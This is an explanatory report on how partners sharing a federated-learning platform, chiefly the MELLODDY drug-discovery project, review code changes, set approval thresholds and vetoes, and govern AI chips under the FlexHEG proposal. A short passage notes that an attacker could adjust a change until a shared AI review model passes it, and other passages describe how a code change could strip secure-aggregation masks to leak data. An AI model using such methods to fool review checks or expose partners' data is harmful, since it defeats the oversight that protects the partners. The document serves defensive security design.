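# Mutual security review of shared machine-learning infrastructure: requiring several partners to approve each code change

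## Why organisations that share a training platform review each other's code

Organisations sometimes train machine-learning models together on one computer system, each using data it would never share with the others. Anyone who can change that system's code may be able to access everybody's data. One response is mutual review, in which the organisations review code changes themselves and a change goes live only once enough of them approve. The best-documented case is MELLODDY, a project of ten drug companies that ran from 2019 to 2022. At least three of the companies had to review every code change made after the security audit, according to Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*.

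Here, a shared training platform means the code, configuration and machines that several organisations use to train models jointly. A partner is an organisation with its own data, models or other assets at stake on that platform.

### What the partners share, and why

Competitors accept the risk because each has too little data alone. Drug companies use models to predict whether a molecule will be active or toxic, and a shortage of measurements often limits the models' quality. The measurements are trade secrets, mostly not yet under patent, so companies won't share them with each other. The ten companies in MELLODDY nonetheless trained models jointly on results from more than 40,000 laboratory tests and about 20 million compounds. Oldenhof and colleagues found the joint models typically 4% better than a company's own at telling active molecules from inactive ones. Even this modest gain is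 worth having, because around 90% of drug candidates that reach clinical studies fail.

Drug companies have continued to work this way. *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, by Apheris, which supplied the software, describes how AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda jointly trained OpenFold3 in under ten weeks. OpenFold3 models how proteins and small molecules fit together.

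Hospitals share training platforms because privacy law restricts what they may do with patient records, and because a single hospital may see too few patients with a given disease to train a useful model, as the European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) explains. Fred Hutch (2026), a cancer centre in Seattle, reports that it and three other American centres are testing eight projects on a common platform. Dana-Farber, also one of the four, reports that the data come from over one million patients.

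All these platforms use federated learning, in which each partner keeps its data and shares only model updates. A central server sends every partner the current model. Each partner trains it on its own records and returns either the model's new weights (its internal numbers) or the changes to them. The server merges what it receives into a new model, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough or a set number of rounds has passed.

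In MELLODDY, each training task ran where its data were stored, and the algorithms moved between organisations as needed. A partner therefore runs code it did not write in the same place as the records it most wants to protect.

A shared training platform depends on a lot of code. Orchestration software hands out training tasks and enforces permissions, aggregation code merges the updates, and model code defines the network and how it learns. Infrastructure scripts create the machines and the connections between them. For this, MELLODDY used Terraform, which sets up cloud resources from written descriptions, and Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of machines. The platform's own code also relies on outside software, called dependencies. Apheris' engineers traced a memory leak that could have stopped training for all five companies to a package inside NVIDIA FLARE, the federated-learning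 framework on which their product runs. The leak was two layers below any code Apheris had written.

A partner's updates can reveal information about its training data even if the data never leave its own servers. Oldenhof and colleagues cite an attack that could use one company's update to tell, with over 90% accuracy, whether a particular compound was in that company's training data. Secure aggregation is a protocol that combines partners' updates without revealing any single partner's update. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which every pair of partners agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One partner adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three partners hold the updates 5, 8 and 2. The first and second share the mask 40, the first and third share 7, and the second and third share 19. They send 5 −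 40 − 7 = −42, 8 + 40 − 19 = 29 and 2 + 7 + 19 = 28. The server learns nothing from any one of these numbers alone, but they add up to 15, as 5, 8 and 2 do. Real updates are long lists of numbers and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime, but the masks cancel in the same way.

Masking protects the messages but not the program that writes them. A change that made the masks predictable, or that copied an update before masking it, would undo the protection even though the mathematics was still sound. In MELLODDY's own risk analysis, Oldenhof and colleagues assumed that the partners had the server and client code audited and verified, so they considered only adversaries who follow the protocol and try to infer secrets from what they legitimately see. They also argued that a partner has no real incentive to sabotage a model that it needs itself. That is reasonable for a partner tempted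 to doctor its own training data, but it does not cover a careless programmer or a thief with no use for the model.

### What a change to the code can do

A bad change can do four kinds of harm.

- It can leak a partner's data: *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes malicious training code that makes a local model encode private samples in its own weights, so that whoever controls the server can reconstruct them from the update.
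- It can leak a model, for instance by sending out the part of the network that each MELLODDY company kept private because it corresponded to that company's confidential tests.
- It can corrupt the training result, so that every partner takes home a model that is less accurate, or that fails in cases an attacker chose.
- It can open the platform to outsiders, as one altered line in an infrastructure script might do by restoring internet access to machines that hold sensitive data.

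(Secure aggregation would get in the way of the attack in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, since the server would see only a sum. But an attacker who can rewrite the training code may well be able to rewrite the masking code too.)

Any of these can happen by accident or on purpose. *Fed-BioMed* (Cremonesi, Vesin and colleagues, 2023), a paper on federated-learning software for hospitals, assumes that hospitals want protection against leaks from "either a malicious source or a manipulation mistake". *FedReady* (2026), which concerns software agents that help to set up federations, describes an accident in which an honest host lost approved fields while constructing synthetic test data. *FedReady* rightly treats this as a bug and explicitly not as evidence about resistance to malicious changes. A careful reader can usually spot a mistake, but an attacker will choose a change that looks harmless.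 The attacker need not be a partner and could be an outsider using a developer's stolen password.

### Audit, change review and run approval

Partners on a shared platform check it at several points, and descriptions of these projects easily blur the checks together.

An audit examines the whole platform at one moment. MELLODDY hired an outside security firm to audit its platform before each yearly use. Dieckmann and Göller report in *IT security of the MELLODDY platform* that the firm reviewed the architecture, processes and code, and ran penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. An audit can find a weakness that has been in the design from the start, but its findings start to go out of date with the next code change.

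Change review asks whether the difference between the old code and the new creates a risk. In each of MELLODDY's first two years, functional faults turned up after the audit and the project had to fix them quickly. Dieckmann and Göller, who both worked at the drug company Bayer, thought the partners' own experts could review such fixes "as long as the changes are small and comprehensible". A reviewer who looks at only a few altered lines has to assume that the surrounding code is sound, and the audit is the basis for that assumption.

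Run approval is a vote on whether to start training. In MELLODDY, the companies' business leads voted after advice from their security teams, and at least six of the ten companies had to be in favour. A company could accept all the code and still vote no because it judged the remaining risk too high for the expected benefit. A yes vote also does not cover later code changes. MELLODDY had a separate minimum of three companies for reviewing changes. In Apheris' project, each company instead vetted and approved the software for its own environment, and a company that was not ready joined the next training cycle.

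### Tying an approval to the program that runs

Reviewers read source code, the text that programmers write, but machines run programs built from that text, often elsewhere and some time later. An approval is of little use if the running program does not match the code that was reviewed. Partners have four technical aids for linking the two.

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A digital signature proves that the holder of a private key endorsed a particular digest. Under the US government's specification, NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

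A reproducible build lets anyone turn the same source code into a program that is identical "bit-by-bit", as Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* puts it. If two partners build the program separately and get different digests, they know they need to find out why. Attestation is a hardware-backed statement of which code a machine is running. In *RFC 9334*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of a healthcare system that sends patient records to another system only after confirming that the other system is in a good state.

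Together, these techniques let partners sign the digest of the version they reviewed, confirm which program that version produces, and check that a given machine is running that program. They do not improve the review itself, because a signature is valid even if nobody read the code properly. NIST points out that the security of any signature system depends on keeping the private keys secret. Anyone who steals a partner's key can approve changes in that partner's name.

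### Who has the power to stop a change

Mutual review means that partners review changes to the shared platform, and a change goes live only once enough of them approve. A written approval rule specifies which changes need approval, how many partners must approve, and whose approval counts. Under k-of-n approval, approval from any k of the n eligible partners is enough. For example, with ten eligible partners and a minimum of three approvals, k is 3 and n is 10.

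A partner with a veto can stop a change, either for everyone or only on its own machines. Fed-BioMed offers hospitals the second kind. When a hospital turns the feature on, researchers' training code cannot run on its machines until the hospital has inspected and approved it. The software then checks the code's digest at every training run so that nobody can substitute different code after approval. The feature gives the hospital no say over changes to the central server.

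In a single-owner audit, one organisation owns and changes the platform, and outsiders inspect it without approving each change. Google's newer federated-learning system, which trains on data from people's devices, is close to this. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) explains that a device can identify, before it uploads anything, every server program that may later process the upload. The programs' digests appear in public logs, and the programs are built reproducibly from open source code, so outside auditors can examine them without owning a participating device. Auditors can inspect the programs and device owners can opt out, but the next version doesn't need approval from either group.

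Organisations can choose an arrangement between separate reviews and a single central review. Flower, a maker of federated-learning software, gives the example of a hundred hospitals that train a medical imaging model together. If every hospital reviews the code for itself, they may repeat the same work a hundred times, and Flower argues that the weakest reviewer then sets the security of the whole federation. If one central authority reviews everything, every hospital has to trust it. Flower's product lets reviewers sign particular versions of an application, and each hospital lists the reviewers whose signatures it accepts. Flower is promoting that product, and its point about the weakest reviewer seems only partly right. A hospital that reviews carelessly exposes its own records first. The others suffer to the extent that the bad code spoils the joint model or gives an attacker a way into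 the rest of the system.

Before partners agree to mutual review, they need to decide which changes require approval, how many partners must approve each one, and whether the organisation that wrote the change may count as one of them. They also need to consider whether reviewers would notice a dangerous change, and whether a third or fourth reviewer would see anything the first two missed. They should ask what prevents an administrator from running unapproved code, and how long an urgent repair would wait for approval while everyone's reserved machines stand idle. Finally, they should compare mutual review with letting one competent owner run the platform and sending in an auditor.

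## How the MELLODDY drug-discovery project reviewed code changes

MELLODDY began in June 2019 as a three-year project with a budget of €18.4 million. According to Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019), the project's ten drug companies paid more than half of this and the European Union paid the rest. The companies were Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Servier.

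Seven technical partners joined the drug companies, and Owkin's *MELLODDY project hits its year one goal* (2020) describes their roles. Owkin, an AI company, provided Connect, software that assigns and tracks training tasks. The Belgian university KU Leuven provided SparseChem, a library for training models on chemical data. Kubermatic built the clusters of machines, and the Substra Foundation ran the technical operations. A team at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics worked on privacy. So the technical partners wrote most of the platform's code, but the data at risk belonged to the drug companies.

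The original plan had no central authority. Kubermatic (2019) described a private blockchain that would log all activity, with a copy of the log at every drug company. Under this plan, all partners would have to approve any communication between the central dispatcher and a copy of the log. By 2022, Oldenhof and colleagues presented a distributed log as optional, because a single central component could do the same job. Somebody still had to read the code, because a log that shows which tasks ran on whose data can't show whether the code in those tasks was safe.

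### Who controlled which part of the platform

The platform ran on Amazon's cloud, with a separate account for each of the ten companies and two central accounts. Kubermatic managed the orchestration account, which held the system that issued digital certificates and the version-control system, which stores the code and its history. Owkin managed the central machine-learning account, which held the model dispatcher.

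Each company's own account held its data and the machines that trained on them. The companies had more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements in total, according to the project's scientific paper, *MELLODDY* (2022). Before a company uploaded any data, the networks in its account lost internet access. The company also removed the chemical structures and the names of the laboratory tests. Each molecule was then represented only by a chemical fingerprint, a long list of numbers that records which substructures the molecule contains.

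The fingerprints gave limited protection. In the project's detailed risk analysis, *Collaborative Drug Discovery* (2022), Pejo, Remeli and colleagues assumed that an attacker could reconstruct a molecule from its fingerprint, because other researchers had done so with reasonable accuracy.

Only a company's operational contact, the person who handled its side of the platform, could access its account, so engineers from the technical partners had to help with faults there remotely, without access. Oldenhof and colleagues report that everyone had to plan around working hours in different time zones, and that one company's mistake could create a lot of extra work for all the others.

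New code could reach a company's data through updates to the platform software or through training algorithms sent over the platform. Each company set up and maintained the software in its own account, which presumably gave it some practical power to hold back a new version. Oldenhof and colleagues describe no formal veto over new versions, although Apheris' later project for the drug industry had one. Each training algorithm consisted of code and a description of the software it needed to run. Every organisation could see the algorithms, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that a company had to approve each one before it ran.

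### Five weeks of auditing, then a vote

MELLODDY trained its joint models once a year, each time on the newest version of the platform. The partners announced the first successful run in September 2020. According to MELLODDY's website, they began the second cycle in April 2021. The project had finished by July 2022, when Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022) reported its results.

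An independent firm, cirosec, audited the platform before each run, and Bayer dealt with the firm on behalf of all the partners. Dieckmann and Göller describe a five-week schedule. The auditors spent two weeks examining the infrastructure, the application and the machine-learning layer. They reported each weakness confidentially, with a severity rating. The technical partners explained the background to the findings, but the drug companies decided which ones to fix, because their data were at stake. Engineers then had two weeks to make the fixes, and cirosec spent a final week retesting them. The platform could go into use only after the fixes had passed.

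The partners chose this tight schedule because an audit spread over several months would have made it harder for them to keep track of the platform's current state and left the engineers less time to change code and work on new features.

Each drug company also had its own security experts review cirosec's findings and the code, and Oldenhof and colleagues report that all partners approved the platform. The partners had jointly defined the security requirements, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's final summary in CORDIS, the European Union's research database. Mathieu Galtier of Owkin, the project's coordinator, called passing the audits the major challenge of the first year.

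The business leads then had the final audit reports when they voted on the run, which needed the approval of six of the ten companies. In each of the first two years, all ten companies and their security teams agreed, which Dieckmann and Göller considered an accomplishment in itself. The project therefore did not test in those years how a run would work with four companies opposed.

### Late changes and the three-company rule

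Dieckmann and Göller thought that the functional faults that appeared after the first two audits were normal for experimental software written quickly. The size of the real runs probably contributed to them. In the third year the platform completed 219 compute plans, each a linked set of training and evaluation tasks, with up to 32 machines per company working in parallel. Oldenhof and colleagues found that memory and communication were the main bottlenecks. Such problems are hard to discover before a full-scale run.

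Repairs had to be quick, because another five-week audit for each one would have made the timetable impossible to keep. A compute plan typically took about 20 passes through the data, and each pass took between 1.7 and 12.9 hours, so one plan could occupy the machines for a day and a half to eleven days. Computing for the third year cost $1.189 million.

The project instead asked experts from the drug companies to review late changes. An expert read the change and signed it off if it posed no risk. The project documented every change and sign-off. Oldenhof and colleagues report that the project accepted a change for the whole platform once experts from at least three companies had signed it off. They mention no exemption for trivial or urgent changes.

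Only drug companies counted towards the three required approvals. Since the technical partners wrote most of the code, the reviewers would usually have been checking someone else's work, and a poor review would have put their own employers' data at risk. The other drug companies, up to seven of them, had to trust experts employed by their competitors.

Neither account explains what happened if three experts approved a change and a fourth objected. If the change went ahead, a worried company could perhaps have refused to install it or pulled out of the run. Either step would have disrupted training for everyone, so an objection may have influenced the decision even without a formal veto.

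Dieckmann and Göller wanted such changes to be small and comprehensible, but they gave no limit in lines of code and did not say what the project would have done with a larger change. Their condition makes sense because the late review was a much lighter check than the audit. The auditors had weeks to study the platform and also tried to break into it. The reviewers, as far as the published accounts show, read the change and decided whether to sign. That can work for a short change to a familiar part of the program, but the effects of a long one may depend on code the reviewers aren't reading.

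A late change also went without outside testing until the following year. If it was still in the code by then, cirosec could examine it in the next audit, but the companies would already have run it on their data. After the third audit there was no next one. (Dieckmann and Göller wrote before that audit, so they could report on late changes only in the first two years.)

### A hypothetical change that removes the masks

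Even a short code change can undo a platform's main protection. MELLODDY added an extra mask to the paired masks of ordinary secure aggregation, one that all the companies knew but the server did not. This mask hid even the combined update from the server, and the companies removed it after receiving the result.

Suppose training keeps crashing shortly after an audit. An engineer traces the crashes to the masking code, finds that everything works without it, and submits a fix of a few lines that skips all the masks. Reviewers can't tell from the code whether the engineer intends to restore the masks later or is stealing data for somebody else.

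Training would still work normally after this change. In the earlier example with three partners, the server would receive 5, 8 and 2 instead of −42, 29 and 28, and the total would still be 15. Every company would get the same joint model as before, so no test of the model's accuracy could reveal the problem. The model would probably be ready sooner, because masking takes a good deal of computing and communication.

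But anyone who could read the server's data would now see each company's update separately. Pejo and colleagues show that such an update can reveal whether a company is working on a particular molecule. The chemical fingerprints in their study had 32,000 positions, of which an average molecule used fewer than 70. If no molecule in a training batch uses a certain position, the update contains only zeros for the weights attached to it. An attacker with only the update and a molecule to test can therefore look up the molecule's positions and check whether most of the weights at every one of them have changed.

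Oldenhof and colleagues gave this risk the highest severity rating, because knowing which molecules a company uses may disclose its business strategy.

They attribute their figure of over 90% accuracy for an attack on a single company's update to Pejo and colleagues, who actually report 82% for the combined update of ten simulated companies. In those tests, the attack never missed a molecule that was present, but it raised a false alarm about a third of the time when the molecule was absent. Higher accuracy is plausible for a single company's update because it mixes fewer molecules together. Pejo and colleagues also estimate a 93% chance that at least one of two different attacks succeeds. They calculated this by treating each attack's accuracy as its probability of success, a method that would give two random guesses a 75% chance of success.

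The attack may also have been harder on the real platform. All the tests used public data, and Pejo and colleagues warn that results on the companies' private data could differ. In their simulations, the attack did no better than random guessing when the partners sent a random 60% or less of the values in each update. Oldenhof and colleagues describe similar compression in MELLODDY. An attacker could probably adapt, though, by checking only the values the company had sent.

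With the masks in place, a successful attack reveals only that one of the ten companies used a molecule. *Privacy @ MELLODDY*, by Pejó, Remeli and Ács, describes hiding which company it was as the main privacy objective. The hypothetical fix would immediately defeat that objective.

A fix that removed only the paired masks would be nearly as harmful, and reviewers could more easily miss the danger. Suppose every company still adds the same extra mask, say 100, and the server receives 105, 108 and 102. It can't read the updates directly, but subtracting one message from another cancels the mask and gives the exact difference between two companies' updates. A reviewer who noticed the remaining mask might wrongly conclude that the updates were safe.

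The privacy researchers in Budapest, who audited the training algorithms and wrote the attacks, were probably the most likely to spot this. But their university was a technical partner, so its reviews did not count towards the three required. The companies may well have asked the researchers for advice, but the published rule did not require it.

### How far the risk analysis rested on audited code

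MELLODDY's risk analysis did not cover the missing masks. Pejo and colleagues first listed the confidential assets and the people who might want them. They assessed each risk by combining its potential harm with the likelihood of a successful attack, then looked for ways to reduce the worst risks. They considered two possible attackers, a participating drug company and the server, and left out hackers, the cloud provider, and software designers who manipulate the learning algorithm.

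That is a sensible way to study what leaks from a platform that works as intended. But Oldenhof and colleagues concluded that secure aggregation and legal agreements together made the remaining risks acceptable, which is true only if the platform is running the right code.

Neither of the reasons given for assuming that partners would follow the protocol applies to the missing masks. A company's need for a good model would not deter it, because it would still receive one. The audit covered the code only as it stood when cirosec finished, so for later changes the assumption depended on the companies that had reviewed them.

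A well-meant repair could also have revealed which partner a molecule came from. Pejo and colleagues simulated ten partners training together for 30 passes through the data, then had one leave while the others continued for another 30. The attack tested for a molecule that only the departing partner had used, and detected it in 26 of the first 30 passes and none of the last 30. If the departure had made no difference, the chance of such a result would be about four in ten trillion. An attacker can therefore tell whose molecule it was, even though secure aggregation worked correctly throughout.

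For this reason, MELLODDY required all ten companies to stay connected throughout training. It also disabled the part of the usual protocol that lets the others continue when one participant drops out. A late change that restored this feature would look like a useful improvement in reliability, because a failure at one company would no longer stop training for everyone, and the masks would still be in place. Reviewers would have to know why the developers had disabled the feature to realise that the change was dangerous.

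Later research has raised further doubts about secure aggregation. *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* describes an attack in which a hostile server tries to tell which of two possible updates a participant sent. It also argues that widespread claims about secure aggregation's privacy lacked a formal basis.

### Missing figures on the reviews

Little is public about how the three-company rule worked from day to day. Neither Oldenhof and colleagues nor Dieckmann and Göller report how many changes the companies reviewed or rejected, how long a review took, or whether any review uncovered a security problem. The project's final summary mentions the independent audit and extensive privacy tests but has no figures on code changes.

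The public deliverables listed on CORDIS include risk management plans, a report on the central infrastructure and, for each yearly version, documentation of the platform that the auditors were to examine. No title refers to an audit report or a record of reviews, although a risk management plan might contain some numbers.

Confidentiality may partly explain why so little about the reviews is public. The auditors reported their findings only to the project team, and a public list of weaknesses could have helped an attacker. The number of changes and the average waiting time would have been much less sensitive. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the rule ever stopped a harmful change or the reviewers ever disagreed. The project documented every change and sign-off, so the partners may still be able to calculate them.

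## Choosing which changes need approval, how many partners must approve, and who may count

As published, MELLODDY's three-company rule applied to every late change, whether it corrected a log message or altered the masks. Partners writing a new approval rule can be more selective, but they should decide which changes it covers before setting the number of approvals, because even a high threshold has no effect on a change the rule doesn't cover.

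### Which changes need approval

Approval should cover changes to dependencies, which are easy to overlook, as well as changes to the platform's own source code and infrastructure scripts. If the build instructions specify the latest version of an outside package, new code can enter the platform without an edit to the platform's own files, so nobody asks the partners to approve it. The partners can prevent this by fixing the exact version and digest of every package, so that an upgrade appears as a change like any other.

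A configuration change can do as much damage as a code change. Suppose a setting controls how many partners must contribute before the server may combine their updates, and somebody deletes a zero, lowering it from 10 to 1. The server can then request an update from a single partner and receive a "sum" with one term. That update carries no paired masks, because there is no second partner to share them with.

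The approval rule needs protection too. If aggregation code needs six approvals but the file containing the rule needs only three, three partners can lower the six to one, and any of them can then approve changes to the code alone. Changes to that file, and to the list of people and keys entitled to approve, should therefore require at least as many approvals as any other change on the platform. Returning to an older version also needs approval, because the partners may have found a flaw in it since they accepted it.

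A typo in the manual doesn't deserve the same scrutiny as the masking code. A platform with ten partners might use these tiers:

- Documentation needs one approval from a partner other than the author's.
- Model code needs three. It runs beside the data, but secure aggregation limits what the server can learn from any one partner's update.
- Aggregation code, infrastructure scripts, dependencies and security settings need six, because one mistake can expose everybody.
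- The approval rule and the list of approvers need eight.

Some teams at OpenStack, an open-source cloud software project whose developers work for many different companies, set different approval rules for different types of change. The OpenStack-Ansible team's policy, set out in *Core Reviewers*, requires two experienced reviewers other than the author for a new feature, and they must come from different organisations or have no affiliation. For a bug fix or a version upgrade, both may work for the same organisation. A change generated by a bot needs only one reviewer. The *Manila team code review policy* also lets one reviewer approve documentation and some automated changes to the list of required packages.

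The OpenStack-Ansible tiers would suit a shared training platform badly because they depend largely on a change's purpose, as its author describes it. The hypothetical repair that removed MELLODDY's masks would have counted as a bug fix, and a compromised package could arrive as a version upgrade. Neither would have needed a reviewer from a second organisation. It is safer to assign tiers by the files a change touches, and to apply the strictest tier when those files fall under several. Even documentation needs some care, since an administrator who follows a false installation instruction can open a machine to outsiders.

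Different changes to settings can also require different numbers of approvals. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe FlexHEG, a proposed system for governing AI chips. A separate processor would check how each chip is used, and a secure enclosure would protect the chip and processor from tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update to the whole system might need a supermajority of the approving parties, while a smaller majority could change a parameter within a set range. On a training platform, one partner's approval might be enough to change the learning rate within agreed limits, but removing the limits would require approval from six.

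### How many partners must approve

Under k-of-n approval, raising k means that more partners would have to collude to approve a harmful change, but also that fewer absences are enough to block a legitimate one. The table assumes ten eligible partners and a change written by someone outside the ten, such as one of MELLODDY's technical partners.

| Approvals required (k) | Corrupt partners needed to pass a bad change without any honest approval | Absences tolerated | Refusals that block a change |
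|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

When k of n partners must approve each change, k corrupt partners can pass a change by themselves, n − k partners can be absent without stopping approval, and n − k + 1 refusals block a change. A partner counts as corrupt if a thief controls its signing key, even if its staff are honest. The number of corrupt partners matters only if the honest reviewers would recognise the change as bad, because a change whose problem they miss can pass without any corrupt partners.

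Under MELLODDY's thresholds, five of the ten companies could block a training run, but it took eight to block a late change to the code. If all ten had been required to approve, one unavailable partner could have delayed approval even when every partner was willing. If each partner has a one-in-ten chance of being unable to respond in a given week, independently of the others, all ten respond in about 35% of weeks, while six or more respond in 99.8%.

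These figures change if the author works for one of the ten partners. If that partner may approve its own change, a threshold of three requires approval from only two others. If it may not, nine eligible partners remain, so a threshold of three tolerates six absences and a threshold of ten cannot be met. The number of partners may also change during a project. If six of the ten leave, a fixed threshold of three tolerates only one absence among the remaining four. A majority rule would adjust as partners join or leave, but with four partners it would also require three approvals.

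A threshold sets how many partners must approve a change, but not which ones. If the platform draws three of the ten partners at random for each change, a partner can expect to review nine of every thirty changes and has to trust its competitors on the other 21. One of those 21 might affect that partner most, for example because only its machines use a particular storage system.

Letting authors pick their reviewers is worse than drawing reviewers at random. Authors soon learn which partners ask hard questions and which approve within the hour, and even well-meaning authors may prefer a quick answer. An author working with three corrupt partners could pick those three every time, whereas a random draw would select all three once in 120 times on average, provided the author can't keep resubmitting the change to get a new draw.

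Random selection makes absences more disruptive, however. If three partners are drawn at random for each change, one absent partner holds up 30% of changes until the platform draws a replacement, whereas a rule that accepts approval from any three of the ten still works with seven away. A reasonable compromise is to draw the required reviewers at random but send every change to all ten partners, so that any of them can read it and object.

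A plain count also treats all partners as interchangeable. Hyperledger Fabric, software for running a ledger that several organisations share, can combine counts with named signers. A policy might require an administrator from one particular organisation and two other administrators, or any 11 of 20 administrators. MELLODDY could have used such a policy to require approval from the Budapest privacy researchers and three drug companies for any change to the masks. The researchers could then have vetoed such changes, and their absence could have delayed an urgent repair.

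Fabric's majority rule counts organisations, and each one decides internally whose signature represents it. A company with twenty administrators therefore has no more weight than a company with two. Even simple policies can behave unexpectedly. Fabric uses up signatures in the order they arrive, so a policy that asks for one member and one administrator can fail if the administrator's signature comes first. That error is inconvenient but safe. It is more worrying that a policy requiring approval from any group on a list always succeeds if the list is empty. Partners should test their rule with missing, duplicate and misordered signatures before relying on it.

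### Vetoes for everyone and vetoes over one's own machines

If all ten partners must approve a change, any one of them can block it for everyone. No company then has to work with code it has refused, but blocking a change keeps the old version in place, and the old version may be less safe. If it leaks data, a partner that rejects the repair keeps the leak open for all ten. A partner could also withhold approval to win an unrelated concession.

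The same tension appears in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which discusses vetoes over large training runs. These vetoes would make it harder for one actor to take a risk on everyone's behalf, but would also give each veto-holder enormous power. The paper points out that well-intentioned vetoes have sometimes blocked progress towards the goals they were meant to serve.

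OpenStack gives individual reviewers a veto of this kind. According to the *Core Reviewer's Guide*, a core reviewer (one of the people trusted to accept code) can vote −2 to stop a change, even if others have already approved it. When the author uploads a new version, the approvals reset, which is sensible because nobody has read that version yet. The −2 stays, and only the reviewer who cast it can remove it, which would be awkward on a training platform if that reviewer fell ill or changed jobs. Partners could require a written reason for each objection and let a larger majority overrule it after a set time.

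A partner's veto is less disruptive if it covers only that partner's own machines. Hyperledger Fabric's *Fabric chaincode lifecycle* describes how organisations agree on the programs that update their shared ledger. By default, a majority must approve a program's definition. An organisation that disagrees can't run the program, but the others can, and their results still appear in its copy of the ledger. If no definition gets a majority, nobody can use the program.

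Fabric's approval covers the program's name, version and operating rules. Organisations can approve the same definition and install different code, which is useful when each wants to add its own checks. On a training platform, this flexibility would be dangerous if the partners believed they had all approved one program. The partners should approve a digest of the actual code.

In federated learning, a local veto can also force a partner out of the run. If a new version changes how partners agree on their masks, a partner that keeps the old version may be unable to take part, and MELLODDY's risk analysis showed that a departure can reveal which molecules belonged to which partner. A local veto also doesn't stop a change to the central server. Partners probably need a shared approval threshold for the common parts, a veto over their own machines, and a rule that training pauses until they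 resolve a disagreement.

### Who may count

Three approvals provide less protection if the same people control the signers. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for k-of-n approval. It computes the update's digest and goes through the signatures, skipping any from a signer who isn't on the authorised list or has already been counted. It checks the rest against the signers' public keys and accepts the update once it has k valid signatures. The program cannot detect whether one company controls two of the signers.

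The partners therefore have to define independence themselves. The author's organisation shouldn't count, because its reviewers may share the author's assumptions, deadlines or manager. Two partners with the same parent company should count as one, as should two that hand their reviews to the same contractor. Otherwise three approvals could reflect only two independent decisions. Mergers and new contracts can change which partners are independent, so somebody has to keep the list of affiliations up to date.

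Shared review tools are harder to avoid. If three companies run the same AI model on a change and just follow its result, they effectively have one reviewer. An attacker with access to that model could also adjust the change until the model passed it. Banning every popular tool would be impractical, but the partners could require at least one approval from someone who judged the change without the tool the others used.

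OpenStack's experience shows why such rules are hard to sustain. *Same-Company Approvals* (Fried, 2019) summarises a discussion about Nova, the part of OpenStack that manages virtual machines. By custom, a change to Nova needed approval from reviewers at more than one company, especially if its author worked at one of them. Typo fixes were exempt. If only one company had the necessary expertise, a reviewer from another would still give a "procedural" approval, which guards against one company pushing a change through but adds little technical scrutiny.

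Most people in the discussion wanted to keep the custom without writing it down. They feared that a written rule would encourage people to look for loopholes or grow into a legal document that nobody read. They also expected enforcing it to be awkward. In the replies, Adam Spiers argued that a rule with loopholes was still a better deterrent than no rule, and that new reviewers could break an unwritten one without realising. Ed Leafe worried that a company confronted with an unwritten rule might feel that everyone was ganging up on it. Morgan Fainberg reported that another team, Keystone, had dropped the rule and trusted its reviewers to ask for outside help.

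Fainberg also pointed out that the project could reverse a bad change and remove a reviewer who abused the role. That is a good argument for OpenStack, but it is much weaker for a platform that holds trade secrets or patient records, because removing bad code doesn't recover data that someone has already copied. Partners on such a platform also know from the start that their interests conflict, so a written rule is unlikely to offend anyone.

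Nova's custom became hard to follow ten months later because there weren't enough reviewers. Gibizer (2020), in *feasibility to keep the two-company rule*, wrote that the rule put an extra burden on the few core reviewers who didn't work for Red Hat. One participant thought it unrealistic to send every Red Hat change through two particular people. Gibizer proposed keeping the requirement for heavy changes, such as those that alter the database structure, and letting two reviewers from one company approve ordinary bug fixes. OpenStack's Manila team has also relaxed its custom and now only encourages reviewers from different organisations.

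A training platform can have the same shortage. Ten partners may be eligible, but perhaps only four employ someone who understands secure aggregation. With a threshold of three, only one of those four can be absent, even though the table allows for seven absences. Before they choose a threshold, the partners should count the people who could actually review changes in each tier.

### What happens if nobody agrees

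Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (FlexHEG), propose an approval rule for AI chips that several states govern together. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states, and the manufacturer would build their public keys into each chip's monitoring processor. All the approvers would have to sign any new firmware, the low-level software that contains the rules. On most platforms, the old version stays in use until the partners approve a new one, but each version of the FlexHEG firmware would expire after a set time, such as three months, unless a majority of approvers extended it.

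Suppose there are five approvers and the current version expires on 31 March. Four want stricter rules and the fifth refuses. The new version can't take effect, but any three of the five can extend the old one to the end of June while they negotiate. If only two are willing to extend it, the chips lock down on 31 March.

The power to extend a version is meant to prevent blackmail. Without it, a single approver could threaten to let everyone's chips expire unless the others met its demands. This threat would be especially dangerous from a state that had secretly found a way to bypass the controls on its own chips, because only its rivals' chips would stop.

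If an extension needs only one signature, though, an approving state could cheat by publicly agreeing to stricter rules and then secretly extending the old version for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures, making chips report which version they are running, and keeping the approvers' keys in devices that won't sign conflicting versions. But requiring more signatures brings back some of the risk of blackmail. If two of three approvers must sign, for instance, any two can block an extension.

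The two researchers also considered k-of-n voting for new rules. They expect major states to resist it, because the others could join forces against one of them, for example by restricting a type of chip that it uses more than anyone else. Each major state would therefore demand enough votes to block new rules alone. (They put this at n − k votes, but the other states would then still have k between them. Blocking takes one vote more.)

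A deadlock would do less harm if expired chips fell back on permanent baseline rules instead of locking down. These rules would allow small computations but not the most advanced AI research. Aarne and Petrie think this would be very difficult to build into early versions. They add that if someone found a security flaw in the fallback version, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation.

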